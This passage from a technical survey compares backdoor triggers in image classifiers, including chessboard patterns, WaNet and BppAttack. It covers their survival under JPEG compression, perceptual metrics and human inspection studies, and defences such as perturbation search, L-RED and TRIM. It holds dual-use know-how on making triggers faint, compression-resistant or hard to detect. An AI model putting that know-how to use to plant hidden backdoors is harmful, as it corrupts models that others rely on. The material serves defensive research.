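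FTrojan failed almost completely, with rates barely above what a classifier without a backdoor would score if the test included the target class. On the faces, FTrojan and BppAttack scored 27 to 33 per cent, which may also be close to that baseline. In a similar eight-class set from the same collection, Yang and colleagues had 28 per cent of the training pictures in their target class.

Halving the resolution of the colour channels in JPEG is enough to cancel nearly all of FTrojan's finest wave, because it averages neighbouring pixels whose changes have opposite signs. BppAttack probably becomes less effective because compression moves pixel values off the 32 permitted levels and smooths away the speckle left by dithering.

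WaNet held up better because it moves edges, and a strong edge contains coarse waves as well as fine ones. In the earlier example, a half-pixel shift changed one column of pixels by 80 grey levels. That change produces coefficients of up to about 110 in waves whose steps are only 10 to 61 at quality 50. Weak edges and fine texture change much less, so compression can still remove that part of the warp.

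The choice of codec made little difference. On ResNet-18, each attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 varied by at most about 5 points across the six codecs, so the failures do not depend on JPEG's blocks or tables. The choice of classifier mattered far more, especially for WaNet.

Compression can also make a failed attack easier to notice. If it removes the trigger, the thousands of poisoned pictures the attacker added are simply mislabelled, which can lower the model's accuracy on clean pictures. On compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent without poisoning, 92.2 per cent with FTrojan, 88.0 per cent with BppAttack and 84.7 per cent with WaNet.

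Narcissus and Sleeper Agent, two clean-label attacks that compute small changes to correctly labelled pictures, also did poorly. On compressed traffic signs, Narcissus succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time and Sleeper Agent 10.0 per cent. Li and colleagues don't give either attack's success rate on uncompressed traffic signs, so the size of the drop is unclear.

Even attacks that use compression as the trigger can fail when the clean pictures are compressed too. Two such attacks, ECA and CBA, rely on compression artefacts to distinguish poisoned pictures from uncompressed clean ones. On CIFAR-10, their success rates were only 23.2 and 27.1 per cent when the clean pictures also had artefacts. Li and colleagues caution that the two attacks were designed for different conditions.

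An attacker who controls the software that compresses the dataset can restore the success rates of FTrojan, BppAttack and WaNet to between 78 and 99 per cent. The victim can sometimes undo this by compressing the pictures again. At JPEG quality 75, a second compression cut FTrojan's restored rate on traffic signs from 89.3 to 17.9 per cent, though it also lowered clean accuracy from 97.4 to 93.1 per cent.

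An attacker who controls the training can also help a trigger survive compression. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack whose success rate on CIFAR-10 barely dropped at JPEG qualities above 30. According to Li and colleagues, attacks of this kind typically require the attacker to take part in training the classifier.

### Deleting the finest waves

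Compression changes a picture in several ways at once, so Li and colleagues also removed only the high frequencies from poisoned test pictures. The attacks' success rates dropped considerably, which suggests that the networks had relied on fine detail.

Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on a chessboard trigger that alternately raises and lowers pixel values by 10 grey levels. With only 20 poisoned pictures in CIFAR-10, all correctly labelled, the trigger worked 95.7 per cent of the time. They then rewrote each test picture as 1,024 cosine waves per channel and deleted the finest ones. Deleting four waves cut the success rate to 47.6 per cent, and deleting 16 cut it to 1.2 per cent. Clean accuracy did not fall, so the network hardly needed those waves to recognise the pictures.

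Yang and colleagues also tried JPEG. The success rate was 44.8 per cent at quality 95 and below 1 per cent at qualities 85, 75 and 50. They attribute the failure to the loss of high frequencies. Rounding the pattern's own coefficients cannot be the whole reason, although the results seem to confirm the worked example. A chessboard of 10 grey levels has a finest coefficient of about 66, which should survive in a flat area even at quality 50. Halving the colour resolution does not explain the failure either, because the pattern is the same in all three channels.

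A chessboard of 2 × 2 blocks survived JPEG better, as expected from the arithmetic. At the same amplitude, it succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time at quality 95, 47.5 per cent at 85, 23.9 per cent at 75 and 3.1 per cent at 50. But the coarser pattern was much harder for the network to learn. These results took 100 poisoned pictures instead of 20. With 20, the pattern succeeded only 33.9 per cent of the time, even without compression.

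### Fine detail and the eye

Making a trigger pattern finer helps an attacker hide it but also makes it easier for JPEG to remove, because JPEG discards fine detail that people can hardly see. The ITU's example quantization steps come from experiments on what people can see. According to the standard, halving these steps usually gives a picture that is nearly indistinguishable from the original. The halved steps correspond to quality 75, at which a single-pixel chessboard disappears from flat areas if it changes pixels by less than 4 grey levels up or down.

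Some triggers that viewers are unlikely to notice can survive JPEG compression, at least in part. At quality 95, JPEG preserves a chessboard pattern of one grey level, which hardly anyone would notice. At lower qualities, part of a fine pattern can survive in textured areas, where viewers are also least likely to see it.

### Smooth and local patterns

Li and colleagues tested neither a smooth wave nor a faint local pattern, so for these the arithmetic offers only predictions.

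Smooth patterns should survive well. The sine wave that Barni and colleagues added to traffic signs repeats every 5.3 pixels. With an amplitude of 20 grey levels, its coefficient for the closest cosine wave is about 63 in every block, while the step for that wave is only 16 at quality 50. An amplitude of 3 would still leave a trace. Their ramp on MNIST changes the average brightness by about 9 grey levels from one block to the next, and JPEG at quality 50 stores that average to within one level. However, such a sine wave is easier to see than a single-pixel chessboard.

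Local patterns are harder to predict, because a single changed pixel contributes to all 64 coefficients of its block. The typical coefficient is an eighth of the pixel's change in brightness, measured in grey levels. The cross that Xiang and colleagues used changes at least five pixels by 70 in all three channels, which gives a typical coefficient of about 20. At quality 90, the steps range from 2 to 24, so most of the cross should survive. At quality 50, only the coarser waves would remain, and the cross would blur. A network trained on compressed pictures might learn the blurred cross just as well, but a network trained on the sharp cross might not recognise the blurred one.

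The four scattered pixels are at greater risk because each changes only one of red, green and blue. Raising blue by 80 raises brightness by about 9, which produces a typical DCT coefficient of about 1. Even at quality 90, JPEG would mostly round coefficients that small to zero. JPEG stores the rest of the change in the chroma channels, where halving the resolution averages the pixel with three unchanged neighbours. A change to green should survive better, since raising green by 80 raises brightness by about 47.

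## Ten attacks measured side by side in 2026

Researchers who design a faint trigger usually test it on images and networks they choose themselves. In October 2026, Tajalli and colleagues tested ten attacks under one protocol, using four image datasets and three kinds of network. The attacks include the BadNets corner patch, the blended image (Blend), WaNet's warping, BppAttack's colour reduction, and the fitted patterns of Narcissus and Grond. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend use weaker patches and blended images in training than in testing. DFST uses a style filter as its trigger, and DFBA writes the backdoor directly into an already trained network.

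Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of each attack in the picture, in the network's weights and in its features, which are the numbers the network computes from a picture just before it chooses a label. They warn against ranking the attacks by these results, because the attackers have different powers. Five of the attacks only poison data, four also control the training, and DFBA edits the network directly.

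### SSIM and LPIPS

Two of the picture measures aim to match human judgement better than PSNR does. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced the first, SSIM (structural similarity). It compares the original picture x with the changed picture y in small windows, and the final score is the average over all windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

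Here μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two pictures. The constants are usually c₁ = 6.5 and c₂ = 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. Identical pictures score 1.

Brightening a flat area of grey level 128 by 10 levels gives an SSIM of 0.997. Applying a chessboard pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 10 levels to the same area gives the same L2 norm and PSNR, but an SSIM of only 0.37. In a textured area with a standard deviation of 20, the same chessboard scores about 0.90. SSIM therefore accounts for masking by texture, but within a window it does not depend on how fine a pattern is.

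The second measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), uses a neural network to compare the two pictures. In the notation of *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), slightly simplified, it is

LPIPS = Σₗ average over positions of ‖wₗ · (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(y))‖²

Both pictures go through a network trained to classify photographs. Fₗ is the normalised output of layer l at one position in the picture, and the weights wₗ set how much each channel of that layer counts. Identical pictures score 0. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) fitted this kind of measure to a large collection of human judgements, and the measure matched them much better than PSNR and SSIM did.

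### Six triggers on CIFAR-10

The table lists averages measured by Tajalli and colleagues, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. The figure for BppAttack's largest change comes from CIFAR-100, whose pictures are the same size.

| Trigger | L1 | L2 | Largest change | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 dB | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
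| Blend | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 dB | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 dB | 0.978 | 0.0043 |
| BppAttack | 24.6 | 0.53 | 0.0196 | 40.5 dB | – | 0.0002 |
| Narcissus, in training | 188 | 3.43 | 0.063 | 24.2 dB | 0.818 | 0.0545 |
| Narcissus, at test | 542 | 9.98 | 0.188 | 14.9 dB | 0.532 | – |
| Grond | 87.6 | 1.62 | 0.035 | 30.7 dB | 0.934 | 0.0029 |

BppAttack is the faintest of the six by L2, largest change, PSNR and LPIPS. Its largest change is 5 grey levels, which suggests the tested version rounds colours without dithering, since dithering can move a value by up to 8.

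By L1, however, the BadNets patch is the smallest trigger. Its L1 norm is about half of BppAttack's, but its L2 norm is five times as large and its largest change 41 times as large. If a trigger changes k values by the same amount a, then

L1 = k·a, L2 = √k·a, L-infinity = a, and so (L1/L2)² = k

The last formula gives a rough count of the values that account for most of the change. Out of 3,072 values, this count is about 22 for the patch and 2,200 for BppAttack. The patch changes a hundredth as many values, but by about 55 times as much. L1 depends equally on the number and the size of the changes, L2 depends less on the number, and L-infinity doesn't depend on the number at all. A small patch therefore has a low L1 norm and a high L-infinity norm. Its L2 norm is still lower than that of Blend or Narcissus.

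For WaNet, the count is about 1,070 values, or a third of the picture, which puts it between the two.

Small patches also tend to score well on SSIM and LPIPS, because both metrics average over the whole image and most of it is unchanged. The BadNets patch has a better SSIM than Grond, though its PSNR is 5 decibels worse. The patch's LPIPS is almost the same as WaNet's, although people find patches much easier to spot than warping.

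### Different triggers in training and at test

Narcissus appears twice in the table because its attacker triples the trigger's amplitude at test time, which lowers the PSNR from 24.2 to 14.9 decibels. Adap-Patch's PSNR drops similarly, from 28.7 decibels in training to 18.2 at test time. Reporting only the training figure can make an attack look much fainter than it is in use.

### Fewer poisoned pictures

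On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, lowering the poisoning rate from 5 to 2 per cent cut BppAttack's success rate from 99.8 to 69.5 per cent, but WaNet's only from 98.5 to 95.3 per cent. Tajalli and colleagues chose 2 per cent for these two attacks because networks have difficulty learning such faint triggers from fewer examples. They used 0.3 per cent for most other attacks, and Blend still succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time at that rate.

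On the other datasets they tested all four of these attacks at 0.3 per cent. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 5% | CIFAR-100, 0.3% | TinyImageNet, 5% | TinyImageNet, 0.3% | Imagenette, 5% | Imagenette, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Blend | 99.7 | 88.6 | 99.4 | 84.2 | 98.9 | 73.5 |
| WaNet | 99.8 | 91.7 | 99.9 | 87.9 | 97.2 | 61.0 |
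| BppAttack | 99.9 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 4.7 | 73.6 | 1.0 |

All four attacks did worst on Imagenette, where a poisoning rate of 0.3 per cent amounts to only about 28 pictures. The number of poisoned pictures doesn't fully explain the results, because BppAttack also failed on TinyImageNet with about 300 poisoned pictures, twice as many as on CIFAR-100.

WaNet can also lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.3 per cent without a backdoor to 66.8 per cent with WaNet at the higher poisoning rate, a loss that an owner might well notice. BppAttack caused almost no loss of accuracy.

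Most of these figures come from one trained network. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, the success rates of BadNets, Blend and BppAttack varied by less than half a percentage point. WaNet's ranged from 63.6 to 99.8 per cent, so even a 20-point gap between WaNet and another attack may be due to chance.

### Other kinds of network

The choice of network made an even larger difference. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent. VGG16 is an older convolutional network.

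| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| WaNet | 98.5 | 99.4 | 22.1 |
| BppAttack | 99.8 | 59.5 | 3.5 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grond | 92.9 | 85.0 | 100 |

Grond changes values by at most about 9 grey levels and succeeded every time, while WaNet changes some values by about 44 and mostly failed. Small amplitude therefore cannot explain why WaNet and BppAttack failed on the transformer. A more likely reason is that their changes depend on the picture, whereas Grond adds the same pattern to every picture.

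The result may not apply to vision transformers in general. This one was less accurate even on clean pictures, at 80.6 per cent against 94.7 per cent for the ResNet-18. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports much higher success rates for WaNet on CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text and often uses a vision transformer. After the attacker adapted CLIP to each of eight sets of pictures, WaNet succeeded 80 to 99 per cent of the time on the classes used in training.

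### Small traces from failed attacks

A low success rate makes the other measurements hard to interpret. On Imagenette with 0.3 per cent of the pictures poisoned, BppAttack left the smallest trace of any attack by one measure of the features and one of the weights, but it succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. The network had not learned the trigger, so it responded to triggered pictures much as it did to clean ones.

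PSNR and SSIM also depend only on the original and altered pictures, so an attacker who changes nothing gets perfect scores. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison without the 15 of 76 trained networks on which the attack succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time. The same attacks still left the smallest traces in the picture, the features and the weights.

### Traces inside the network

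BppAttack had the smallest traces in the picture, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Triggers that are faint in the picture can be conspicuous inside the network. BppAttack's triggered pictures often formed a separate group in the features, and its networks tended to contain channels that reacted unusually strongly. On average, its traces ranked at the 15th percentile in the picture, the 67th in the features and the 70th in the weights, where 0 is the smallest. There is less evidence that making a trigger fainter in the picture makes it more conspicuous in the weights. The correlation was −0.24, but its confidence interval included zero.

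### Asking people to look

Nguyen and Tran designed the inspection test that several later papers copied. They picked 25 traffic sign images at random, made a triggered copy of each and mixed the copies with the originals. They explained the attack to 40 people, who then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers per attack. Guessing would produce 50 per cent wrong answers. People were wrong 28.0 per cent of the time for WaNet, and between 2.6 and 7.7 per cent of the time for attacks that used a patch, a blended picture, a sine wave or a fake reflection.

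WaNet was therefore much harder to spot than the older triggers, but participants still flagged 61.4 per cent of the warped signs, compared with 17.4 per cent of the clean ones. BppAttack and LIRA were even harder to spot in similar tests, where error rates were close to 50 per cent.

For the February 2026 paper *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, 20 people who had heard what backdoor triggers typically look like tried to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five. With 200 groups from each of three datasets, they chose wrongly 80.8, 80.4 and 79.5 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent expected from guessing. But this attack targets training pictures made by an image generator, whose own flaws help to hide the trigger, so the result is weak evidence of how well people would spot a chessboard pattern on an ordinary photograph.

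What people can compare a picture with matters a great deal. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, tested 20 attacks, half of them backdoors and half adversarial examples, and collected 1,526 completed questionnaires from computer science students. Some students saw each picture beside its original, some saw three clean examples from the same dataset first, and some saw no clean pictures for comparison. The table gives the percentage of pictures they flagged:

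| Comparison available | All attacks | WaNet | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9 | 28.5 | 5.2 |
| Three clean examples | 62.2 | 17.8 | 12.5 |
| None | 67.9 | 32.6 | 23.7 |

Students who couldn't see the original flagged more of WaNet's warped pictures than those who could, but only because they were more likely to flag any picture. They flagged warped pictures 9 percentage points more often than clean ones, compared with 23 points for students who saw the original. Students detected patches at average rates of about 90 per cent under all three conditions.

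Liu and colleagues also checked how well numerical measures predicted what people noticed. When the students saw the original, the rank correlation with detection had an absolute value of 0.82 for PSNR, 0.78 for LPIPS and 0.77 for SSIM. Without the original, these values fell to 0.48, 0.59 and 0.50. This makes sense because all three measures compare a picture with its original, which the students could not do in that case. The measures worked best for faint noise over the whole picture and poorly for patches and transformations such as warping.

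### What a quick look misses

These tests mostly measure what people notice at a glance. In the side-by-side test by Liu and colleagues, the median participant spent 91 seconds on 20 pairs of pictures. The researchers enlarged the small pictures fourfold but did not exaggerate the changes.

Researchers who study image compression use more sensitive tests. In *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, Men, Lin and colleagues (2021) enlarged pictures, amplified their differences from the original and flickered between the two versions. In more than 1.7 million answers, these aids made small differences easier to detect. In *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*, Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) combined all three. They doubled the size of the picture and every difference, and switched between the two versions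 every tenth of a second.

They measured visibility in just noticeable differences. One unit is the difference at which people pick the more distorted of two pictures 75 per cent of the time. The same compression damage measured about twice as many units with the aids as when people switched between unaltered versions by hand. People might therefore see a trigger with the aids that they would miss in an ordinary test.

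Numerical measures cannot replace such a test when the changes are very small. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, compared 36 quality measures on 9,618 compressed pictures and found that the measures disagreed more as the differences between pictures shrank.

Flickering and amplifying differences both require the original picture. With the original, subtracting the two files reveals even a change of one grey level, and nobody has to look at the picture. Without it, an inspector can still enlarge the picture and stretch its contrast. If a patch of sky runs from 195 to 205, stretching that range to fill the whole scale turns a chessboard of 2 grey levels into one of 51. Stretching does not help with grass or leaves, whose pixel values may already fill most of the scale.

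## Finding a faint trigger by searching for a small perturbation

Someone who receives a trained classifier without its training set may never see a poisoned image, so they have to look for evidence of a backdoor in the network itself. Xiang and colleagues show in the detection paper that a faint trigger leaves such evidence. Normally, a perturbation added to every image of one class must be large to make the classifier assign most of them to another class, but in a backdoored classifier a small one is enough. The defender can therefore search for any small perturbation that has this effect, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

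### One search for each pair of classes

For a source class s and a target class t, the defender looks for a perturbation v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₂, so that f([x + v], clipped) = t for at least a share π of the images x in class s

The images are clean ones that the defender has collected, and Xiang and colleagues set π to 0.8. A share of images rises in jumps, so it gives a search no slope to follow. They replaced it with a smooth quantity, the probability p that the network assigns to the target class:

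J(v) = average of p(t | x + v) over the images in class s

The search starts at v = 0 and takes small steps in the direction that raises J fastest. It stops once the classifier assigns a share π of the images to the target class. J does not penalise a large v, but starting from zero and stopping early keeps v small. The result may not be the smallest possible perturbation, but it only has to be much smaller for a backdoored pair of classes than for the others. CIFAR-10 has 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so the defender runs 90 searches.

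The gap between class pairs with and without a backdoor can be wide even when the trigger is not especially faint. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 networks with a chessboard trigger that had an L2 norm of 1.2, six times their usual strength. Pairs without a backdoor needed a perturbation of about the same size, 1.24 on average. For the backdoored pair, the search found a chessboard with a norm of only about 0.10, because a network trained on a strong trigger also responds to a much weaker copy. The weaker copy changes a typical pixel value by about half a grey level, while the perturbations for the other pairs change it by nearly 6.

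### Testing the smallest perturbation

To decide whether the smallest of the 90 perturbations is suspiciously small, Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each perturbation's size, r = 1/‖v‖₂, so that unusually small perturbations give unusually large values. They then fit a Gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has a long right tail, to the reciprocals from ordinary pairs.

The defender doesn't know which pairs the backdoor affects, but a backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine. The defender therefore leaves out the nine largest reciprocals and fits the curve to the other 81, correcting for the omission. When the curve was fitted to all 90, the method caught only about half of the attacked networks, because the suspicious values had stretched the curve.

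If G(r) is the probability that an ordinary pair has a reciprocal below r, the probability that the largest of 90 would be at least as large as the one observed is

p = 1 − G(r_max)⁹⁰

This is called an order-statistic p-value, and the defender flags the network when it is below 0.05. Suppose only one ordinary pair in 1,000 would have a reciprocal this large. With 90 pairs, p = 1 − 0.999⁹⁰ ≈ 0.086, which is above the threshold. At one in 10,000, p ≈ 0.009 and the defender flags the network. The formula treats the 90 searches as independent, which is only roughly true because nine searches share each target class.

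### Results for the chessboard and the four pixels

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 networks, using 100 clean images per class. For each kind of network, the table gives the number of correct verdicts out of 25. The table also covers Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence that searches for a small patch, in versions that measure the patch's mask by its L1 or L2 norm.

| Networks | Perturbation search | Neural Cleanse, L1 | Neural Cleanse, L2 |
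|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 | 4 | 16 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| No backdoor | 25 | 21 | 18 |

The perturbation search had to identify both the correct source class and the correct target class. In the two chessboard networks it got wrong, it still identified the target, but the source it chose was another class on which the trigger also worked. When perturbations were measured by their L1 norm, the search detected all 25 four-pixel networks.

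The attacks with one source class all used automobiles and trucks, which look alike. However, the search flagged none of the 25 clean networks, so this resemblance alone was not enough to cause a detection.

### Why a small patch is the wrong thing to look for

Xiang and colleagues describe the change that Neural Cleanse searches for as

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·v

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and v holds the colours of the patch. The search raises the probability of the target class and penalises the sum of the mask values, so it favours patches that cover little of the picture.

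This method suits a trigger like the BadNets square, an opaque patch of 3 × 3 pixels that has a mask total of 9 and looks the same on every picture. It suits a chessboard pattern less well. To raise mid-grey pixels by 1.3 grey levels by blending in white, the mask needs a value of about 0.01 at each of 512 pixels. The total is only about 5, which is small enough for the method. But the same mask raises a black pixel by 2.6 levels and leaves a white one unchanged, while the real trigger adds 1.3 to both unless the value clips. The penalty also pushes all 512 tiny mask values towards zero, which probably makes the pattern hard to find.

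The results in the table suggest that detection suffered more from another assumption, that a trigger works on images from every class except the target. Neural Cleanse runs one search per target class and requires the patch to work on images from all the other classes together. A trigger planted only in automobile images may not work on the rest. Neural Cleanse found the chessboard every time when all nine other classes were sources, but its L1 version missed the four-pixel trigger in 16 of 25 networks when there was only one source.

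A test in *L-RED* supports this explanation. Xiang and colleagues searched without a mask for an additive perturbation that also had to work on all the other classes. The search found all 20 attacks with nine source classes, but only 4 of the 20 with one source class. They designed a competing method and ran these comparisons themselves, using fainter triggers than those Neural Cleanse was originally tested on.

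### Fewer searches and fewer clean images

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 ordered pairs, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, has 999,000. The pairwise search also needs a fair number of clean images. It detected more than 80 per cent of the four-pixel networks with ten images per class, and its results levelled off above about 25 images per class. With very few images, even an ordinary pair may need only a small perturbation, because the perturbation has to work on only those images and is close to an adversarial example.

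*L-RED* reduces both costs by running one search per target class on images from all the other classes, while adjusting how much each class counts. If q_s is the share of class s that has moved to the target so far, and Q is the weighted average of these shares, each class gets a weight

w_s proportional to exp(q_s / T), with T = −log Q

Early in the search, few images have moved, so T is large and all classes count about equally. At Q = 0.1, a class with 90 per cent of its images moved counts about 1.5 times as much as a class with none moved. At Q = 0.8, it counts about 56 times as much. The search therefore settles gradually on the likely source classes, which helps because the class with the largest share of moved images at the start may be ahead by chance.

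Xiang and colleagues tested this on 60 networks attacked with the lattice or the square. With eight clean images per class, *L-RED* detected all 60 and raised no false alarms on ten clean networks, while the pairwise search detected 29 and raised three false alarms. With only two images per class, *L-RED* still detected 56, with one false alarm. On CIFAR-100 it took less than three hours with one clean image per class, while the pairwise search would have taken several days.

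### Similar classes and triggers without a fixed pattern

A classifier that already mistakes some cats for dogs needs a smaller perturbation to mistake most of them, so a pair of classes with no backdoor can look as if it has one. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues track the share of misclassified images as the perturbation grows during the search. They fit a curve through those points, extend it back to the size at which the share would have been zero, and add that extra length to the perturbation's size. Because the correction depends on existing mistakes, it does not help with two classes that lie close together but that the network rarely confuses, and they leave that problem open.

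The search also assumes that adding the same perturbation to every picture can activate the backdoor. Another version relaxes this assumption by adding the perturbation to the output of the network's first layer instead. It detected 22 of the 25 four-pixel networks and all 50 chessboard networks, with no false alarms. It also detected a chessboard trigger that multiplied every other pixel value by 1.02, which adds 0 to 5 grey levels depending on the pixel, and a trigger that pasted in a patch. The original search detected the multiplied chessboard but not the patch.

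All of these triggers act in the same places on every picture. The experiments did not include warping or colour reduction, whose pixel changes depend on the picture. WaNet's resistance to Neural Cleanse suggests that such triggers are harder to find this way.

### Cleaning a poisoned training set

A defender who trains the classifier has the opposite problem, with plenty of images but no guarantee that any of them are clean. For this case, Xiang and colleagues added a second requirement in the reverse-engineering paper. Adding v to images labelled s should still turn them into t, but subtracting v from images labelled t should also change the labels that the network gives to as many of them as possible:

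J(v) = average of log p(t | x + v) over images labelled s + average of log(1 − p(t | x − v)) over images labelled t

Subtracting the trigger from a poisoned automobile labelled "truck" leaves an ordinary automobile, and the network classifies it as one. The same subtraction usually doesn't change how the network classifies a real truck. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, runs the search for every pair of classes, and removes the images whose classification changes when the pattern is subtracted. The defender then trains a new network on the remaining images.

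The subtraction term matters a great deal for a global pattern. Without it, the search for pattern A, the chessboard, found only a few patches of the pattern. These patches were enough to activate the backdoor, but subtracting them left the rest of the chessboard in place and identified none of the poisoned images. For pattern F, the L shape, the search without the term still identified 96 per cent of the poisoned images.

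With both terms, the defence detected all 18 attacks on both the wide and the compact network and identified the correct target class. It raised one false alarm on 12 networks trained on clean data. It removed 83 to 100 per cent of the poisoned images, along with up to 21 per cent of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images did not fall.

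The lowest removal rate was 83 per cent, for pattern E with one source class on the wide network. In that case the search recovered only the one pixel the network had learned. The remaining 85 or so poisoned images were too few to plant the backdoor again, and the attack's success rate fell to 3.5 per cent.

The defence detected the chessboard trigger at every amplitude from 1 to 9 grey levels. It identified 95.8 per cent of the poisoned images at 1 level but only 71.3 per cent at 9, probably because the search stops at a weak copy of the strong pattern, and subtracting that copy leaves much of the trigger behind.

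Xiang and colleagues also tested the defence against a pattern fitted to a surrogate model, as in the attack by Liao and colleagues. The defence removed 96.4 per cent of the poisoned images and cut the attack's success rate from 92.2 to 6.7 per cent. The pattern worked about 10 per cent of the time even in a clean network.

### Looking for a separate group in the features

Two earlier defences look for poisoned images without reconstructing the trigger. Both use the features that a trained network computes for the images in each class:

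- Activation clustering compresses the features to about ten numbers per image, splits the images into two groups and treats the smaller group as poisoned.
- Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the images that lie furthest out along it.

Xiang and colleagues helped both methods considerably by supplying the target class. They also let spectral signatures remove 1,000 images, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones. The table gives attack success rates (%) after retraining for the attacks with one source class.

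| Pattern | Wide: spectral signatures | Wide: activation clustering | Wide: perturbation search | Compact: spectral signatures | Compact: activation clustering | Compact: perturbation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chessboard | 1.7 | 26.7 | 4.9 | 94.8 | 99.3 | 1.9 |
| B, lattice | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C, cross | 98.3 | 92.7 | 2.2 | 97.6 | 80.6 | 2.6 |
| D, square | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
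| E, four pixels | 88.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 93.4 | 32.5 | 3.1 |
| F, L shape | 73.6 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 79.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Whether a pattern was global or local did not determine which methods worked. All three worked on the lattice, but the two older ones failed on the cross. The choice of network mattered more. In plots of the three-source attacks, the poisoned images formed a distinct group in the wide network's features but were mostly mixed in with the clean images in the compact network's. When the older methods found the right images, they were sometimes slightly better than the perturbation search. They are also much faster, since the search took about 46 minutes on the wide network, nearly as long as training it.

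### Removing suspicious regions from a picture

A defender who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its labels cannot search using the network's gradients. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes TRIM, a defence for this situation that also needs no clean images. TRIM divides each incoming picture into regions with a ready-made segmentation model and skips any region larger than a quarter of the picture. It then erases one region at a time, fills the gap with plausible content and runs the classifier on the result. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it fills in all the marked regions together and uses the classifier's label for the repaired picture.

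Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average success rate from 97.9 to 3.8 per cent, but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.9 to 85.8 per cent. Some of that loss is expected, since erasing part of the object can also change the label. On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM cut the average success rate from 78.5 to 5.1 per cent, though one of the five attacks had succeeded only 10.5 per cent of the time without it. TRIM did worst against a trigger that a generator computes separately for each picture, and that attack still succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time.

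The main tests used 3 × 3 pixel triggers, and others included larger patches, two triggers at once and triggers scattered over several places. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test a faint chessboard over the whole picture, and the method seems poorly suited to one. Erasing one region leaves the pattern everywhere else, and a few patches of chessboard were enough to activate the backdoor in experiments by Xiang and colleagues.

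Filling a gap realistically took nearly six seconds on a powerful graphics card, while a simpler method took a fiftieth of a second. TRIM also saves its results for regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures it had to fill in only about a tenth of the candidate regions.

### Other triggers after the known one stops working

A defender who finds a trigger can also try to repair the network by training it to ignore that trigger. The 2026 paper *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* questions whether this is enough. The researchers averaged a network's features over clean pictures and over the same pictures with the trigger, and took the difference between the two averages as the backdoor's direction. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, moving the features of clean pictures 60 per cent of the way along this direction raised the average probability of the target class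 from about 7 to 90 per cent.

They repaired networks with two existing defences. BAN retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean one. They then searched for a new change to each picture that would push its features along the backdoor's direction and produce the target label. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and chance is about 10.

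| Original trigger | Original after BAN | New changes after BAN | Original after NAD | New changes after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-Aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

A low success rate for the original trigger clearly does not make a network safe. It is less clear that the new changes use what is left of the backdoor, because the researchers fitted each one to a single picture, like an adversarial example, which needs no backdoor. Before any repair, a standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor's direction and changed pixel values by at most 8 grey levels already reached the target class 97 to 99 per cent of the time on the BadNets, Blend and WaNet networks.

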